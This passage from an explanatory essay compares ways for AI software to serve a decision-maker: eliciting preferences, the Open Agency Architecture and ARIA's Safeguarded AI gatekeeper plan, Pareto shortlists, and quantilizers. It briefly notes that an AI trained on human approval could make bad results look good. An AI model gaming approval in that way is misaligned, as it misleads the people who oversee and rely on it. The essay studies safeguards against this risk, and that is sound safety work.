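It then asks whether the council would rather have a certain 60 or a gamble with a 99.9% chance of 80 and a 0.1% chance of the disaster. The council should gamble if it values the disaster at −15,000, but not if it values it at −30,000. Suppose it answers wrongly 27% of the time, like Enke and Shubatt's subjects. If it takes the gamble, the probability that its value is −15,000 becomes

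(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

This raises Plan C's average to 60.9, still just below Plan B's. If the council takes the gamble again when asked a second time, and its errors are independent, the probability rises to 0.88. Plan C's average then rises to 63.1, so the software now picks Plan C.

No answer to a single question could change the plan here, so software that looks only one question ahead would not ask. But asking two questions is worth about 0.64 units on average. Craig Boutilier addressed this problem in 2002 by treating the whole series of questions as one decision problem, so that the software plans several questions ahead.

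The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. A council that overlooks small probabilities would take the gamble both times even if it valued the disaster at −30,000, and the software would assign 88% probability to the wrong value. To detect this, the software could offer a guaranteed 79 instead of 60. The council should then refuse the gamble whichever of the two values it places on the disaster, so if it accepts, it has probably ignored the disaster.

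Software can also learn from past decisions instead of from answers to new questions. Stewart, Wood and colleagues fitted scores to records from the earlier lung allocation system to estimate how much weight each factor had carried. This shows people the priorities built into their current rule, but an AI that adopted those weights would also copy the rule's mistakes.

### Writing an objective, inspecting the results and revising

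People do not have to write a perfect objective the first time if they can see what it would lead to. In an online debate about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one participant proposed training AI systems to achieve formally stated goals inside a simulation of the world. People would look at the results and rewrite any goal that led to something they disliked. Training would never reward the AI for human approval, so the AI would have no incentive to make bad results look good.

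Another participant replied that the goals would either leave out most of what people care about or be as hard to write as any complete objective. People who search through goals for results that look good would also still select, to some extent, for results that only look good, though less than if training rewarded approval directly.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (known as davidad), proposes a more ambitious plan. AI systems would build a formal model of the world, which people would review much as programmers review code. Other AI systems would help people state, in the model's language, what must not happen. A further system would train inside the model, and a checking program would try to prove an upper limit on how likely its behavior is to violate those requirements. Representatives of the people affected would then read reports comparing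 the proposed policy with doing nothing, and decide whether to use it.

The conditions mostly rule out harms instead of describing a good world. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie relay Dalrymple's comparison that one can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. They add that some of the AI systems would look for situations that meet every written condition but still leave people unhappy.

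The model also works with sets of probabilities, where each plan is scored by the least favorable probability in its set. If the chance of disaster under Plan C could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.002, Plan C scores only 20, so the city builds Plan B. This protects the city from an overconfident forecast, but the city would give up about 4 units if the true chance were 0.0005.

Kolly and Segerie list several weaknesses of the plan. It is expensive, and the leading AI companies might have to stop building larger models for a year or more while others carried it out. Someone would also have to decide whose wishes count and how much. And a proof applies only to the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the broader approach as combining a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. Even a flawless verifier would have approved a lung policy tested in a world model where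 type O patients could receive any lung.

Dalrymple's plan developed into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The program originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). In November 2025, ARIA dropped the program's machine learning work because it expected general-purpose AI to gain many of the needed abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

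The program's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program now builds tools that help AI agents write mathematical proofs about software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity. It lists water and wastewater operations among possible later uses. The program will end in late 2027. Ammann points out that as AI does more of the proving, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

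Human error enters through those audits, because revising an objective until the results look good is itself a search. Suppose that, of every 100 objectives a council might write, 15 lead to good plans, 80 to plans with harms it would notice, and 5 to plans with harms it would miss. If the council used its first draft, it would have an 85% chance of a harmful plan. If it keeps drafting new objectives at random until it sees nothing wrong, the chance falls to 25%, because 5 of the 20 objectives it would accept lead to plans with harms it would miss.

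How much people overrate the result they choose also depends on how many results it was selected from. In the selection model described earlier, the best-looking of 20 results is overrated by about 1.3, and the best-looking of a million by about 3.4. People who write each revision themselves will rarely try many more than 20. This limit on overrating disappears if an AI drafts a million objectives and presents the one whose results it predicts the council will like most.

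### Setting limits, then letting a person choose

A machine can also remove options and leave the final choice to people. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. They found the Pareto set and left policymakers to choose from it.

Wang argues that this method does not show whether two remaining options are equally good, impossible to compare, or far apart in value. It would keep both preventing a genocide and having a piece of cake, because each is better on one measure, so it settles only the easiest comparisons.

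It may also leave too many options. Suppose a million plans have unrelated rankings for cost and water quality. The tenth-cheapest plan survives only if it has the best water of the ten cheapest, which has a chance of 1/10. Adding up these chances for all the plans gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14

Fourteen plans are few enough for a person to compare, but the same reasoning gives about 104 plans for three goals and 1,900 for five, and more when the goals conflict.

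People need limits or a rough objective to shorten the list further. For example, a strict limit on the chance of a very large loss removes Plan C, and the council can then choose between Plans A and B without deciding exactly how bad the disaster would be. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail similarly uses a limit on harm to decide which forecasts people see. But a limit can also remove the best option, as it might have for the brain tumor patient whose physician overrode the usual brainstem limit.

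A rough objective can work well if its errors differ from the chooser's. Suppose an AI uses a rough objective to shortlist the top four of a million plans for the council, whose errors are as large as the objective's but independent of them. In the selection model, the council's choice is worth about 3.7 on average, compared with 3.4 for the plan with the highest score. The council overrates its choice by only about 0.8, because the AI did not select plans for their appeal to the council.

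The errors are unlikely to be fully independent if the council wrote the objective. Members who forgot the river when they wrote the objective may also overlook it when they read the forecasts. All four plans may then drain the river, so the council should be free to reject the whole list.

### Sampling from the better options

The last design, the quantilizer, keeps the written objective but picks at random from the options that score well instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. To illustrate the risk of taking the best-scoring option, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI told to win money on the stock market. The AI might cause a crash because its objective includes no penalty for one.

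A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives each option the probability that people would ordinarily choose it. It ranks the options by the objective, keeps the top share q of the base distribution, and draws one option from that share. Apart from a small adjustment at the cutoff, the chance of drawing option a is

P(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the top share, and 0 otherwise

No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. If c(a) is the harm an option does, and is never negative, then

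expected harm = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The sum on the right is the average harm of an ordinary choice. The bound covers every kind of harm, including those nobody thought to mention in the objective.

A smaller q gives better results but a weaker guarantee. The table shows the trade-off in the selection model.

| Method | Most it can multiply ordinary harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
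| Sample from the top 10% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Sample from the top 1% | 100 | 1.9 |
| Sample from the top 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| Take the best of a million | 1,000,000 | 3.4 |

If engineers' ordinary water plans do 0.01 units of unforeseen harm on average, sampling from the top 1% of them does at most 1 unit on average. That limit is acceptable only if the base distribution, here the engineers' ordinary plans, is safe enough. If the cheapest 1% of those plans all drain the river, a quantilizer that ranks plans by cost and samples from the top 1% will drain the river every time.

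Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If an AI makes ten separate decisions by sampling from the top 10% each time, a disaster that requires one particular combination of decisions could become 10 billion times as likely. The multiplier stays at 10 only if the AI samples once from the top 10% of complete ten-step plans.

One critic considers quantilizers a failure because a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose plans must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, and researchers had already judged restrictions on an AI's output inadequate. Sampling from the top 0.1% (q = 0.001) corresponds to about 10 bits. The comparison shows that a quantilizer does little searching, which limits both its usefulness and the damage from a flawed objective, but it does not invalidate the bound on harm.

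A quantilizer can also produce a menu, for example by drawing four plans from the top 1% and letting the council pick one. Even if the council always picks the most harmful plan, the expected harm is at most 400 times that of an ordinary choice, because one plan cannot do more harm than all four together. If the council's errors are independent of the objective's, its choice is worth about 2.3 on average in the selection model. A single draw from the top 0.1% is worth only slightly more, and its limit on harm is 2.5 times as high.
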